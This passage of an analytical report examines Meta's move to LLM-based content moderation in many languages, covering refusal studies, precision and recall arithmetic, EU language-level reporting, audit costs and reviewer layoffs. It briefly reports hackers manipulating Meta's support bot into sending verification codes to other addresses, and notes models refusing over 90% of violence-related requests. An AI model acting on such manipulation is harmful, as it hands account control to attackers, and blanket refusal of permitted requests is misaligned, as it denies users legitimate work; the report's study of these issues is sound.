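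Nicolas Suzor, a Board member who helped lead the research, concludes in *An Export We Don't Want* that the models are somehow reflecting the restrictions of repressive countries. The full report is more careful and says that the Board could not determine the cause. Taiwan is a reason for caution because it has strong protection for free speech but the fifth-highest refusal rate of the ten, higher than every other place in the permissive group. Perhaps the models have learned to avoid topics that are sensitive for China, wherever the criticism is aimed. The two groups had almost the same refusal rates for opinions and for violence.

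This is only indirect evidence about moderation, because refusing to write a flyer is a different decision from removing one. A moderating model applies a given rule to a post someone else wrote. Its developer may have trained it to avoid producing controversial material, which could embarrass the company, without affecting its ability to recognise that a user's flyer is allowed. The models refused more than 90% of the requests involving violence, even for permissive countries, but this doesn't show that they would remove 90% of violent satire.

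The two behaviours could still have a common cause. If a model has learned that criticism of the Thai king is illegal and dangerous, it might rate a post mocking him as more harmful than one mocking the king of the United Kingdom. Researchers could test this by giving the models the same flyers along with Meta's rules and counting how many flyers the models would remove. They would also need to run the test in Thai and Khmer. The Board used only English, to keep differences in language ability from distorting the comparison between countries, so its results do not show how the models behave in low-resource languages.

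### How far do these results apply to Meta?

Test sets contain far more hate speech than a real platform does. About two thirds of the sentences in SEAHateCheck, for example, are hateful. If a system catches 90% of violating posts and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones, about 95% of its flags are correct in a test where half the posts break the rules. On a platform where only one post in 1,000 breaks them, the same system correctly flags 90 of every 100,000 posts and wrongly flags 4,995, so fewer than 2% of its flags are correct.

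Meta would not remove posts with a system that imprecise, so it would set a higher threshold. The worse a model separates hateful posts from harmless ones in a language, the more hateful posts it misses at the same precision. A ten-point difference in F1 on a test could therefore mean a much larger difference in how much hate speech stays up.

Native speakers also disagree about what counts as hateful. In AfriHate, the agreement score, on which 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, ranged from 0.46 in Somali and Tigrinya to 0.81 in Kinyarwanda and Zulu. With three labels to choose from, 0.46 means two people chose the same one for about 64% of tweets. No model can match every annotator when they disagree. But disagreement alone doesn't explain GPT-4o's score of 56 in Tigrinya, because the trained classifier scored 74 against the same labels.

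Part of that gap is better explained by the classifier having learned how these annotators applied their definitions. Meta uses different definitions. AfriHate counts attacks on people for their politics as hate speech, and these make up about three quarters of its hateful Tigrinya tweets. Meta's rules on hateful conduct protect people for characteristics such as ethnicity and religion, but not for their political views. A system that applied Meta's rules perfectly would therefore leave up many tweets that AfriHate labels as hateful, and would score poorly. Small changes in wording matter too. *'Ghaib in Translation' aka Unseen Harm* (2026) cites research in eight languages other than English in which prompt design critically affected how well LLMs detected hate speech.

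Meta has some advantages over the researchers. It can show a model the account's history and other posts, whereas most of these tests provide a single sentence or tweet. It can also use stronger models than GPT-4o, which is more than two years old. A current model would almost certainly do better on AfriHate, though some of the improvement could come from training on the tweets, which are public. The results from South-East Asia suggest that the differences between larger languages will keep shrinking.

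There is much less reason to be confident about accuracy in small languages. AfriHate, UbuntuGuard and SEAHateCheck together cover fewer than 30 languages, most of which have millions of speakers. Researchers can only build a test where they can find native speakers to label posts and, usually, some existing text. Reaching 98% of people online takes somewhere between 100 and 900 languages, depending on how Meta counts. If Meta's list is long, most of the languages on it would have no independent test of this kind.

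## What do Meta's figures show, and who can check them language by language?

Independent tests cover few of the languages that Meta now claims to handle, so its own figures matter a great deal. Meta has announced its worldwide results only as totals. The main exception is the European Union, where the law requires accuracy figures for 24 official languages. Anyone checking Sinhala, Amharic or Quechua has to work from averages that mostly reflect much larger languages.

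### What Meta tested

| Result | What Meta counted | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 more scam attempts stopped a day | Attempts to trick people into giving away login details | What its review teams had caught |
| Over 80% fewer user reports | Reports of accounts impersonating the most impersonated celebrities | Not stated, presumably reports before the test |
| Twice as much adult sexual solicitation caught, with over 60% fewer mistakes | Violating content found, and an undefined "rate of mistakes" | Its review teams |
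| 7% fewer views of harmful ads | Views of ads with scams and other serious violations | Not stated |
| 13% fewer mistakes and 10% more violations found | Decisions under Meta's content policies | Human reviewers |

The first four results come from Meta's March announcement. According to The Decoder, the *Financial Times* reported the last one in June, from tests Meta had run since March. Meta did not break down any of these results by language.

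The system catches 5,000 more scam attempts a day, which suggests better recall. But Meta did not say how many attempts it still misses, or how many legitimate messages the system blocks. Meta removed more than 159 million scam ads in 2025, or about 435,000 a day. The additional 5,000 looks modest by comparison, though ads and attempts to steal logins are different things.

The celebrity result depends on users noticing and reporting fake accounts. A singer known only to Sinhala speakers is unlikely to be among the world's most impersonated celebrities. And if few Sinhala speakers report fake accounts, the number of reports can't fall by much, however well the system works.

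The most impressive result is that the new system catches twice as much sexual solicitation as Meta's review teams, but this is an odd comparison. Software made 78% of Facebook's removals in the EU for sexual solicitation and explicit language in the first half of 2025, according to Meta's report under European law. The new system could therefore catch twice as much as the reviewers and still catch less than the reviewers and the old software combined.

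Meta's old methods also made many mistakes in this category. When users in the EU appealed against these removals, Meta restored the post in about 58% of cases, compared with 12% for hateful conduct. Cutting mistakes by 60% is easier where there are so many to cut. (The 12% doesn't prove that Meta was better at judging hate speech. It may just be less willing to change its mind about it.)

The gains of 13% and 10% are much smaller, and probably closer to what the systems achieve across all the rules, since Meta presumably chose its best results for the announcement. If reviewers get 10 decisions in 100 wrong, a model that makes 13% fewer mistakes gets 8.7 wrong. The model can easily achieve an overall gain that small while doing badly in some languages. If it got 20 in 100 wrong, twice the reviewers' error rate, in languages that account for 5% of decisions, it could still average 8.7 by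 getting 8.1 in 100 wrong in the other languages.

Some employees doubt that Meta measures the models' performance well enough, according to heise online's account of the *Financial Times* article. They said the models had blocked or hidden harmless posts. Meta rejects the criticism.

### A standard that depends on the language

Meta's condition for switching to AI is that a system must beat the existing ones "in all of our tests". This is a demanding condition in English, where Meta has hundreds of reviewers and years of labelled posts. In a language outside the old 80, Meta may have almost no existing system, in which case almost any model would beat it. Meta may also have no experienced reviewers in that language to compare the model with.

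Meta's EU report describes how this testing worked for its older tools in 2025. Before a full launch, a new tool only recorded what it would have done, and human reviewers checked those decisions against current posts. After the launch, Meta monitored the number of removals and appeals, and the share of appeals that succeeded. Engineers might investigate if any of these looked abnormal.

The first check requires people who read the language, and the second depends on users appealing. If a tool wrongly removed hundreds of Tigrinya posts and hardly anyone appealed, the appeals data would look normal. Meta hasn't said whether it monitors the new systems the same way, although it promises to evaluate every model continuously after deployment.

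### Precision

In December 2025, Meta published its first worldwide figures for precision, the share of removals that were correct. *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) reports precision of more than 90% on Facebook and more than 87% on Instagram. Meta says it was around 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram by the end of June 2026.

Instagram's wrong removals therefore fell from as many as 13 in 100 to about eight. Facebook's figure may not have changed, since "more than 90%" could already have meant 91%. Meta does not say how much of Instagram's improvement came from the new AI. It could also have improved its precision by retraining reviewers or removing fewer doubtful posts.

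Meta also reports that it wrongly removed less than 0.1% of everything people posted in the third quarter of 2025. This covers the same mistakes as the one-in-ten figure, but the percentage is much lower because it is a share of all content instead of a share of removals. Meta removed less than 1% of all content, so this percentage would have been below 1% even if every removal had been a mistake.

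Meta's *Precision* (2025) describes how Meta takes a sample of the content it has acted on and has people label each item as violating or not. Sometimes two people label the same item and a third settles any disagreement. The measurement covers most enforcement actions, but not all. Meta says it samples content in "multiple languages" and is confident that the result is representative of the world, but it doesn't say how many languages or which ones. If a language isn't in the sample, the system's performance in that language doesn't affect the published figure.

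Even for the languages in the sample, measured precision depends on how well the labellers understand the posts. If the sample had included the mistranslated Burmese post about Chinese policy, labellers working from the same translation would probably have counted its removal as correct.

### Prevalence

Meta's estimates of prevalence, the share of views that go to violating content, moved in both directions over the same months.

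| Content | From | To | Meta's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violent and graphic, Facebook | 0.19–0.20% (Q3 2025) | 0.15–0.16% (Q4 2025) | Adjustments to detection software |
| Violent and graphic, Facebook | 0.15–0.16% (Q4 2025) | 0.20–0.21% (Q2 2026) | Real-world events |
| Violent and graphic, Instagram | 0.09–0.10% (Q4 2025) | 0.14–0.15% (Q2 2026) | Real-world events |
| Adult nudity and sexual activity, Facebook | 0.10–0.11% (Q4 2025) | 0.07–0.08% (Q2 2026) | LLMs closed gaps in enforcement |

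The fall in nudity, of nearly 30%, is the only one of these changes that Meta credits to LLMs. It is weak evidence of how well they moderate different languages, since judging a nude photograph rarely requires reading the caption.

The fall in nudity appeared in the first report that was expected to reflect Meta's use of AI to help measure prevalence. Meta may therefore have changed how it finds nudity and how it measures what remains at about the same time, which would make the fall harder to interpret.

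Suppose that 10 of every 10,000 views are of violating posts, and that the AI that labels the sample misses three of them. Meta would then report a prevalence of 0.07% instead of 0.10%, although users would see just as many violating posts. Nothing suggests that this happened with nudity, which current models recognise well. The risk is greater for hate speech in languages that the models handle poorly. If Meta used similar models to remove posts and to label the sample, they would tend to miss the same posts, which would stay up and be left out of the reported prevalence.

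Human labelling can also distort the figures. For example, changes to reviewers' training raised measured prevalence in late 2025. AI might label more consistently from one quarter to the next. To check whether its labels are also correct in a given language, Meta would need native speakers to relabel part of the sample without seeing the AI's labels.

### How an average hides a weak language

In a hypothetical case, 95% of removals are in languages where Meta is 92% precise, and the other 5% are in languages where it is 70% precise. Overall precision would be 0.95 × 92 + 0.05 × 70, or 90.9%, which is almost exactly what Meta reports for Facebook. Out of a million removals, 50,000 would be in the weaker languages, and 15,000 of those would be wrong. Removals in these languages would be wrong nearly four times as often as removals in the others.

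The total can also improve while the weaker languages get worse.

| | Share of removals | Precision before | Precision after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger languages | 95% | 92% | 93% |
| Weaker languages | 5% | 70% | 60% |
| All languages | 100% | 90.9% | 91.4% |

In this example, Meta could truthfully announce that its overall precision had risen, even though the share of removals that were wrong had grown from 30% to 40% in the weaker languages.

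Even if every removal in the weaker languages were a mistake, overall precision would still be 87.4%, about the level Meta first reported for Instagram. A worldwide average near 91% is therefore consistent with almost any level of precision in small languages, high or low.

Changes in a single language are even harder to see in Meta's worldwide prevalence figure. If a language accounts for one view in 1,000, its prevalence could rise from 0.1% to 1% and the worldwide figure would rise by less than a thousandth of a percentage point. Meta publishes prevalence as a range a hundredth of a point wide, more than ten times the size of that rise.

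### What European law requires

The EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to report indicators of accuracy for their automated moderation, "broken down by each official language of the Member States" (Article 42(2)(c)). The European Commission's reporting template uses the EU's 24 official languages. These exclude Turkish, which the Act's wording could arguably include because it is an official language of Cyprus.

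For the first half of 2025, Meta met this duty by reporting an "automation overturn rate", the percentage of automated removals that it later reversed. On Facebook the rate ranged from 5.9% in Slovenian to 24.7% in Maltese, and was 10.7% in English.

These rates don't consistently rise or fall with the number of reviewers. Spanish had more than 3,000 reviewers and a rate of 20.6%, while Estonian had three and a rate of 6.4%. Irish had none and a rate of 6.3%. Estonian users may have appealed less often, or the software may have mostly removed things like spam and nudity in Estonian and left harder posts alone. These explanations are more likely than the software being better at Estonian than at Spanish.

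A language with more wrongful removals can have a lower overturn rate. For example, if 100 of 1,000 automatic removals in one language are wrong and half of the people affected get their posts back, the overturn rate is 5%. If 200 of 1,000 are wrong in another language but only a fifth of the people affected get their posts back, the rate is 4%. Meta calls the measure only a "directionally approximate indicator of accuracy", since not all errors lead to a restored post and not all restored posts were errors.

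Meta's overall overturn rate was 4.1%, lower than the rate for any of the 24 languages. This may be because the total also covers Instagram and seems to include more than posts. Meta's software closed about 105 million Facebook accounts in the EU in those six months, mostly for account integrity problems, and the company rarely restores such accounts. If the total includes them, they would lower the overall rate a lot. The 4.1% alone gives far too favourable a picture of how often Meta restores posts.

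Since the second half of 2025, new EU rules have required platforms to report accuracy, precision and recall for each language in a standard format. Trujillo and colleagues checked the first such reports from eight large platforms and found that only Meta's Facebook and Instagram covered all 24 languages. LinkedIn covered 22 and X seven. Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube reported by country instead of by language, and Pinterest gave neither breakdown.

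These are the overall figures that three of the platforms reported for themselves:

| Platform | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 100% | 96% | 52% |
| Instagram | 100% | 97% | 73% |
| YouTube (users' content) | 98.9% | 86.4% | 0.15% |

Accuracy here is the share of all decisions that were right, including decisions to leave harmless posts alone. It is almost useless when violations are rare. If 100 of 100,000 posts break the rules, a system with Facebook's precision and recall removes about 54 posts, of which 52 are violations and two are harmless, and misses the other 48 violations. With about 50 mistakes in 100,000 decisions, its accuracy is 99.95%, which rounds to 100%. The effect is even clearer in YouTube's figures.

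Recall is more informative than precision here. By Meta's own figures, its automated systems missed nearly half of the violating content on Facebook. Some of those misses were probably deliberate, since Meta adopted narrower filters and a higher threshold in January 2025. The 96% precision figure can't be compared directly with the worldwide 91%, which includes reviewers' decisions.

Meta now has to measure precision and recall in Maltese, which has about half a million speakers. This weakens any argument that measurement by language is impractical for small languages, though the Maltese estimates may be rough. Meta has no such duty for most under-served languages, including Burmese, Sinhala, Amharic and Tigrinya, which are not official EU languages. Catalan isn't one either, though it has many more speakers than Maltese. Meta says it has additional reviewers for EU posts in other languages,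 but its report gives no accuracy figures for those languages.

### Can outsiders check the European figures?

Platforms calculate these numbers themselves, and outsiders can test them only indirectly. The law also requires platforms to file a statement of reasons in a public database for each moderation decision. Facebook filed 184 million for the second half of 2025. Each statement records details such as the type of content and the rule it broke. Researchers can use the statements to count removals, but they can't judge whether any removal was right because the statements don't include the post or a link to it.

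Comparing the database with platforms' summary reports can still reveal contradictions. Facebook and Instagram reported extensive automated moderation in their summaries, but marked no decisions in the database as fully automated. Trujillo and colleagues recommend caution in drawing conclusions from either source. The Act also gives researchers a right to request data from platforms, but they have faced substantial barriers in using that right.

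The Act lets users take disputes over individual decisions to certified independent bodies outside the courts. In the first half of 2025 these bodies sent Meta 491 decisions about Facebook, of which 295 reversed what Meta had done. Meta implemented the outcome in 32% of disputes.

One such body, Appeals Centre Europe, received nearly 10,000 disputes about several platforms, on content in more than 50 languages, well beyond the EU's 24 official ones, according to Tech Buzz Ireland's *Appeals Centre Europe’s First Transparency Report Shines Light on Social Media Mistakes*. More than three quarters of its decisions went against the platform, but that share is not an error rate, because the centre rules for the user when a platform fails to send it the content, and people who pursue a dispute that far probably have better cases than most. Spread evenly, Meta's 491 decisions would come to only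 about 20 per official language, too few to say much about any of them.

### What the Oversight Board has asked for

Aswad and the Oversight Board's three other co-chairs responded a few days after Meta's March announcement. They expected considerable benefits if the plans met their goals. The new systems could wrongly remove fewer posts, and could be better at explaining decisions and moderating low-resource languages. The systems could also find violations on a scale human reviewers can't match, and spare those reviewers some of the most disturbing material.

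They were worried about sarcasm, humour and coded language, which AI still handles badly, and about bias and hallucinations, in which a model makes things up. They also doubted that Meta's safeguards would keep up with a fast-moving crisis. Their broadest concern was that LLMs would in effect decide what people may say, and that human rights might not be central to those decisions. They wanted companies to audit the models' actual performance regularly and to retrain them with human involvement.

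The co-chairs urged Meta to publish the results of its testing and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system fail), to show how the models perform "across different cultures and conflict zones". This would be a big improvement on a worldwide average, but a conflict zone can contain several languages. A single result for Ethiopia could hide poor performance in Tigrinya behind better performance in Amharic. To reveal such differences, Meta would have to publish results for each language within a country, and probably for each dialect of Arabic.

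Meta's main findings for the first half of 2026, which it published after this request, contain no such results.

The Oversight Board followed its July study of political speech with *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation* (2026), published on 1 October. In it, the Board announced research that will draw on "early, confidential access" to the deployment of Meta's LLM-based enforcement. The Board also asked the public for research on moderation in low-resource languages and for recommended ways to test and audit such systems.

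This is the closest any outside body is known to have come to the new system. But the planned report is guidance for the whole industry, and the Board has not promised error rates by language. Confidentiality may also limit what the Board can publish about Meta.

Meta has to respond publicly to the Oversight Board's non-binding recommendations. The Board's *From Bold Experiment to Essential Institution* reports that Meta has implemented 75% of more than 300 recommendations. Meta uses a looser measure and says it has committed to implementing, or exploring whether it can implement, 80% of 326.

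In 2021, the Oversight Board recommended an independent review of Arabic and Hebrew moderation, and Meta commissioned BSR to do it. The review compared wrongful removals in the two languages, which is the kind of check the new systems need. Meta then took about two years to follow BSR's advice on Arabic dialects, and it has not shown that mistakes fell, so outsiders can't tell how well the changes worked.

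### What would an audit by language take?

Measuring precision in each language would be fairly cheap. An auditor would take a random sample of removals in the language, ask native speakers who know Meta's rules to label them, and calculate the share that were correct. The required sample size is approximately

n = 1.96² × p × (1 − p) ÷ d²

where p is the expected precision, d is the margin of error, and 1.96 is the value for 95% confidence. For a precision of 80% and a margin of five percentage points, n is 3.84 × 0.8 × 0.2 ÷ 0.0025, or about 246. If 80% of the sample were correct removals, the true figure would probably lie between 75% and 85%. That is precise enough to show that a language is well below Meta's average of 91%.

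For 200 languages, this comes to about 49,000 removals. It would take about 111,000 if Meta's list has 450 languages, and about 221,000 if it has 900. The sample needed for each language hardly depends on the language's size, except that very small languages need smaller samples. If Meta removed only 300 posts in a language in half a year, labelling 136 of them would give the same margin of error.

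Each language needs its own sample. If a language accounts for one removal in 1,000, a worldwide random sample would need about 246,000 removals to include 246 in that language. So the sample behind Meta's global figure probably can't provide reliable results for small languages, even if it includes some of their posts.

If two people labeled each of the 49,000 removals, and each label took two minutes, the work would take about 3,300 hours, or roughly a year of full-time work for two people. Spread over 200 languages, that is about 16 hours per language. Finding the people would be harder, because two native speakers per language means 400 people, and each may need the couple of months of training that Liu and colleagues describe. Even so, Meta can afford this if it can afford to apply its rules in hundreds of languages.

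An auditor would need four times as many labels to halve the margin of error to 2.5 points. Separate figures for ten rules, such as those on hate speech and fraud, would take ten times as many labels, or nearly half a million for 200 languages. It would make sense to start with the rules that depend most on language and the countries at greatest risk of violence.

Only Meta, or someone it gives access to, can sample the posts it has removed, because the public can no longer see them. Meta's *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board* says the company has expanded researchers' access to the Meta Content Library, a collection of material from its platforms. That may help researchers find violations that Meta has left up, but not check its removals. Meta could give the Oversight Board or another auditor a random sample of removals with users' names taken out. The auditor would then hire its own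 labellers, so that Meta was not judging its own removals.

### Why recall costs far more

To measure recall, an auditor needs a random sample of violating posts, including the ones that Meta missed. Nobody has a list of the missed posts, so the auditor has to search for them among all posts, most of which are harmless.

If one post in 1,000 breaks the rules, finding 246 violating posts means labelling about 246,000 posts in that language. At two minutes per post, with one labeller each, this takes 8,200 hours, while measuring precision takes about eight hours. Covering 200 languages would mean labelling 49 million posts. Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues had 540,000 tweets labelled, covering eight languages.

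A small sample can make moderation look more effective than it is. If one post in 1,000 breaks the rules and Meta catches half of those posts, an auditor who checks 1,000 of the posts still up will find no violations about 60% of the time.

An auditor needs fewer labelled posts when violations are more common. If one post in 100 incites violence during a conflict, about 25,000 labelled posts would be enough, although the auditor would have to find labellers quickly in the middle of a crisis.

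Auditors can also save work by checking more of the posts that a model rates as suspicious and fewer of the rest, then weighting the results to correct for the uneven sampling. This works well if the model gives most violating posts a high score. A model that performs poorly in Tigrinya may give incitement in Tigrinya a low score, and most of the missed posts would then be among the low-scoring posts, few of which the auditor checks.

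## What happens to reviewers, user reports and local partners?

The reviewers who already work in each language are the best placed to label posts for an audit, but Meta intends to use fewer of them. In March, the company said it would "reduce our reliance on third-party vendors for content enforcement" and strengthen its own systems and workforce, according to the Irish broadcaster RTÉ. The Star's *Meta to reduce role of outside content moderators in favour of AI* (2026) pointed out that Meta did not name the vendors that would lose work. Meta also did not say how many reviewers would go.

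### How quickly is AI taking over?

The most detailed account is the *Financial Times* report from June, which cited four people with knowledge of the plans. They said LLMs had replaced about 50% of human review requests, presumably posts and ads that would otherwise have gone to a person. Meta wanted to cut human review further by the end of 2026, possibly by more than 90% for some types of content.

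Summaries of the report differ on when LLMs took over that half. The Decoder puts it in 2025, but 凤凰网科技 and the Ukrainian outlet Економічна правда, in *Facebook прискорює заміну людської модерації штучним інтелектом*, both write "this year", meaning 2026. The later date is more likely because it also fits what Meta said in March, when it described the rollout as just beginning. If so, the change took less than six months.

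LLMs have probably taken the easiest posts, which need the least time, and left people with the hard ones. Replacing half of the requests therefore probably reduces the need for reviewers by less than half.

Social Media Today overstated the 90% figure when it concluded that AI would soon make virtually all decisions about posts and ads. The sources were referring only to certain types of content. Suppose those types make up 30% of requests, AI handles 90% of them, and people still review half of everything else. Reviewers would then handle 38% of the original requests (3% plus 35%). Nobody outside Meta knows the real proportions, either overall or in languages such as Tamil and Amharic.

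The switch could reportedly save Meta billions of dollars a year. Meta denies that this is the purpose and says it wants to make better use of a fast-improving technology, but cost is probably part of the reason. Meta plans to spend at least $130 billion on AI chips and infrastructure this year, according to The Next Web's *Meta planned to cut some teams by 60%*, and it has acknowledged that a wider reorganisation was partly about cutting costs. A company can both save money and moderate better. The motive matters most when these goals conflict, for example when a model is cheaper than the reviewers in some language but does a worse job.

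Some employees think the change is happening too fast. One told the *Financial Times* that there was not enough oversight for such a rapid rollout. Hackers got into about 20,000 Instagram accounts by asking another of Meta's AI tools, a support bot, to send verification codes to a different email address. Meta says it has fixed the flaw. The incident gives the employees' worry some support, because Meta released an AI system with power over people's accounts before finding a fairly simple way to abuse it. But it is weak evidence about the accuracy of moderation, since the bot handled customer support and did not judge posts.

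### Which reviewers have lost their jobs?

On 20 May 2026, Meta cut about 8,000 jobs, roughly 10% of its staff, and it moved another 7,000 people into AI roles the same week. It had planned a second round of cuts for November, but Zuckerberg cancelled it the night before the May cuts. The Association for Progressive Communications (APC), an international network of digital rights groups, reports in *Meta’s AI ambitions and platform integrity in South Asia* that those laid off included members of the integrity teams, which work on hate speech, disinformation and similar abuse. The number of integrity staff laid off and the countries they worked on are not public.

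Contract reviewers are not Meta employees, so their job losses are in addition to the 8,000. heise online reports that the first to lose their jobs will be those whose employers' contracts Meta does not renew.

The largest documented job loss came before the March announcement. In 2025, the Canadian company Telus laid off 2,062 people in Barcelona after its contract with Meta ended, according to The Straits Times' *Meta in Spanish lawsuit over mass content moderator layoffs* (2026). More than half had already begun legal action over alleged pay discrimination based on language and origin. In September 2026, a small union asked a court to cancel the layoffs, which it called retaliation.

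When a site in Europe closes, people elsewhere sometimes take over its work. Israel (2026), in *TikTok y Meta desmantelan sus equipos de moderación en Europa*, reports that TikTok and Meta are counting on AI but also moving some of the work to cheaper countries.

There seem to be no public figures for how many moderators were lost in Africa and Asia in 2026, by language or in total. In Kenya, more than 1,000 annotators were left without work in February when Meta abruptly ended a major contract, according to RMIT's *The Repost* (2026). Annotators label data for training AI rather than moderate posts, but the cut may have reduced the number of people who could label posts in East African languages.

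Then in November, Sama, an American company with a large office in Nairobi, told creditors that it was winding down and blamed lawsuits, according to *Former Meta and OpenAI Contractor Sama Liquidates, Citing Lawsuits* (Perrigo, 2026). *In Nairobi’s Silicon Savanna, African workers are taking on Big Tech* (Hellerstein, 2023) reported that Sama had once done most of Facebook's moderation for Africa. By 2026 it was no longer a Facebook contractor, so its liquidation took no reviewers away from Facebook.

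These cases suggest a particular risk for small languages. A single review site may serve dozens of countries. If all the reviewers for a language work at one site, Meta could lose all of them by ending its contract with the vendor over costs or a legal dispute. It could move the work to another vendor, but that vendor would have to find and train new reviewers who speak the language.

The same percentage cut would also affect languages with few reviewers more. A 90% cut would still leave Spanish with about 300 people, who could spot a new insult or check a model's decisions, but it would leave Latvian, which has three reviewers, with nobody.

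### What do local reviewers do besides making decisions?

Reviewers' decisions also serve as labels for training models, so if people stop reviewing content in a language, the supply of new labels ends and the existing ones slowly go out of date.

When software handles the easy cases, the labels also change, because reviewers then see mostly posts that the model classified with low confidence. Those posts are useful for training, but the model can also misclassify a post with high confidence, and no reviewer will see that post unless someone appeals or Meta sends reviewers a random sample.

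Reviewers also supply the answers Meta tests a system against before deploying it. Meta would need to repeat the test for every change of model, such as its move from Gemini to Muse Spark. It can reuse old answers for posts whose meaning hasn't changed, but it needs new ones to test whether the new model understands this year's slang.

People who read hundreds of posts a day in one language may notice a new term, such as the song lyric "sipangwi", long before it appears in a training set. Software could detect that the word had suddenly become common in reported posts, but someone who knows the song and the politics would still have to explain what people meant by it, and whether it was a threat or a joke.

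Human reviewers have usually decided appeals. A user who appeals needs a reviewer, human or automated, that won't simply repeat the first mistake. A second model that learned from the same decisions might well repeat it. If the same model judged both the post and the appeal, Meta would also lose one of its main warning signs, the share of removals it reverses, because that share could fall just because the model gave the same answer twice.

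Meta says it will rely more on in-house experts for difficult cases. Whether this makes up for the loss of contractors depends on which languages those experts read. An expert on hate speech policy who doesn't know Sinhala would have to depend on the model's translation and could miss what the model missed.

Two native speakers for each of 450 languages would be 900 people, about 6% of the 15,000 reviewers Meta has reported. They could label samples, test new models and warn of new slang, while AI made nearly all the routine decisions. Two people could not handle every appeal in a large language or cover all the dialects of Arabic or Quechua, but two would still be far more than many languages have ever had.

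### The case for replacing reviewers

In languages that have never had reviewers, AI has no reviewers to replace, and even a mediocre model may be an improvement as long as Meta sets a high enough threshold to avoid mass wrongful removals. In languages with hundreds of reviewers, Meta can cut many jobs and still have enough people to check the results. The greatest danger is probably to languages with perhaps three to 60 reviewers, where a modest cut could remove most of what Meta knows about the language.

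Software can also assess a post within seconds of it appearing, even on a Sunday night or during a riot. A model that could read Amharic and recognise that a name, a photograph and an accusation together amounted to a threat could have acted on the posts about Meareg Amare the day they appeared.

The work also harms the people who do it. *Meta Faces Fresh Pressure Over Content Moderators' Mental Health* (Ngugi, 2026) reports that moderators hired by Sama in Nairobi say it left them with lasting psychological damage. The Oversight Lab, an African human rights organisation with no role in Meta's Oversight Board, is calling for compensation and tighter regulation of outsourcing. Meta has tried to reduce the harm with tools that blur images, remove colour or warn reviewers about what is coming, and in 2025 it made these tools available to other companies. Reviewers would be better protected if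 they didn't have to see the images at all.

This argument is strongest for material that takes the least local knowledge to judge. Meta lists repetitive reviews of graphic content among the tasks best suited to AI, and a model can recognise a beheading without reading the caption. AI could review such videos while people continued to judge insults, rumours and threats. This division would not remove all the harm, because hateful text can also be distressing, especially for a reviewer from the group under attack. Reviewers who lose their jobs no longer have to watch the videos, but they also lose their income.

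The Oversight Board wants companies to share the benefits of generative AI beyond English-speaking and Western markets, and to keep evaluating how well automated systems work for the users most at risk. Companies could do both with far fewer reviewers, though the evaluation would still need some people who speak those users' languages.

### Can users report posts in their own language?

Since January 2025, Meta has acted on milder violations only after someone reports a post. This makes users part of the detection system. They have to recognise that a post may break a rule, find the reporting menu, choose a category and trust that someone will act.

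The reporting menu normally appears in whichever language the user has chosen for the app. Facebook supported roughly 110 languages in 2021. If Meta's moderation systems now handle several hundred, many people will write in a language that the software can moderate but have to report abuse in another. The app isn't available in Luganda, for example, so a Luganda speaker who can't read English may not manage to report a post, and Meta would see fewer reports without knowing why.

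A user can report a post without reading the rules, which Meta has translated into even fewer languages, but knowing the rules makes it easier to choose the right category and argue an appeal. Meta does not publish the number of reports by language or a list of the languages in which a user can complete every step of a report. Both would be much easier to produce than accuracy figures.

User reports also depend on who sees the post. If everyone in a group shares the same hatred, perhaps no one will report the post. The people it attacks might not be in the group, or might not read the language.

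Meta also leaves some reported posts without human review, a practice that GLAAD, an American LGBTQ advocacy group, called "gravely concerning", according to Axios' *Facebook's content-review black hole* (2023). Meta has had to ration reviewers' time, but it could use an LLM to process every report, including one about a post that only 200 people will see. That would help speakers of small languages more than most, if the model interpreted their posts correctly.

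### Trusted Partners and crisis measures

Meta has a separate channel for its Trusted Partners, local civil society groups that can report dangerous content and explain what it means locally. In 2025, Meta removed more than 60,000 pieces of content because of the programme, and partners contributed in more than 20 countries and territories.

That is about 164 removals a day worldwide, or about eight per country if spread evenly over 20 countries, which is too few to replace ordinary moderation. The programme is more useful for what its partners know. In 2025, partners warned Meta about escalating violence in the eastern Democratic Republic of Congo and the risk of attacks between communities. Meta then designated the situation a crisis. It also asked partners which false claims might lead to violence, so that it could remove posts repeating them without assessing each claim again.

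The six Myanmar organisations that alerted Facebook to the chain messages of 2017 did much the same job. A formal channel is an improvement, but it still depends on groups having the time to monitor Facebook and being safe doing it, and on someone at Meta acting quickly. Meta names the countries where partners helped but not the partners' languages. A group in Kinshasa that works in French and Lingala might miss a threat in one of the country's many other languages.

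Meta's Crisis Policy Protocol sets out what the company can do when violence threatens. In Congo, Meta clarified its policies for reviewers, checked the keywords it uses for detection and applied stricter rules for high-risk places. It can also switch proactive detection of hateful conduct back on by default, as it did in Libya, so that it doesn't depend on user reports when waiting for one is most dangerous.

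The expansion to more languages could matter most in these situations. Turning on a filter achieves little if it can't process what people write. In Libya, most people write a dialect of Arabic that differs considerably from the standard language, and a model that handles the dialect poorly could miss incitement or remove posts from people describing attacks on them. Meta hasn't published how many posts the filters caught in Libya or how many of the removals were mistakes.

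Crisis measures also start only after Meta recognises a crisis. The company had monitored eastern Congo since the conflict resumed in late 2021 and had already taken some measures, but it designated the conflict a crisis only as the fighting intensified in 2025. Dehumanising posts can appear for years before the first attack, as they did in Myanmar. Under the current approach, many of those posts would stay up unless users reported them.

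### Community Notes

Community Notes deal with misleading posts, not hate speech or threats. Users write short corrections, and other users rate them. Meta publishes a note only if people who usually disagree find it helpful. This system has replaced professional fact-checkers in the United States, but Meta still works with fact-checkers in other countries.

The notes work in English, Spanish, Chinese, Vietnamese, French and Portuguese. Before expanding the programme abroad, Meta asked the Oversight Board for advice, which the Board published in March 2026. The Decoder's *Meta's own supervisory body warns that Community Notes are no match* summarises research the Board considered, which found that X users rate and publish notes in other languages far less often than notes in English.

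A Community Note needs agreement from enough raters who can read it, including people from opposing political camps. A language with 50 active contributors who nearly all share the same politics might never produce that agreement. Even in the United States, Meta publishes only about 6% of proposed notes. It published around 900 in the first six months, while in the EU it labelled about 35 million Facebook posts over the same period with the help of fact-checkers. These figures overstate the difference, because software can attach one fact-check to many copies of a false claim, but the gap is still enormous.

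Agreement between rival groups can also be harmful. If both are prejudiced against a minority, a note that repeats the prejudice may win support from both and be published as a helpful correction. A consortium of South Asian organisations gave the Board evidence of this kind of problem in X's notes in India, where divisions of religion, caste, ethnicity and language overlap. Adding more languages would not fix it, because the problem is how the system measures disagreement.

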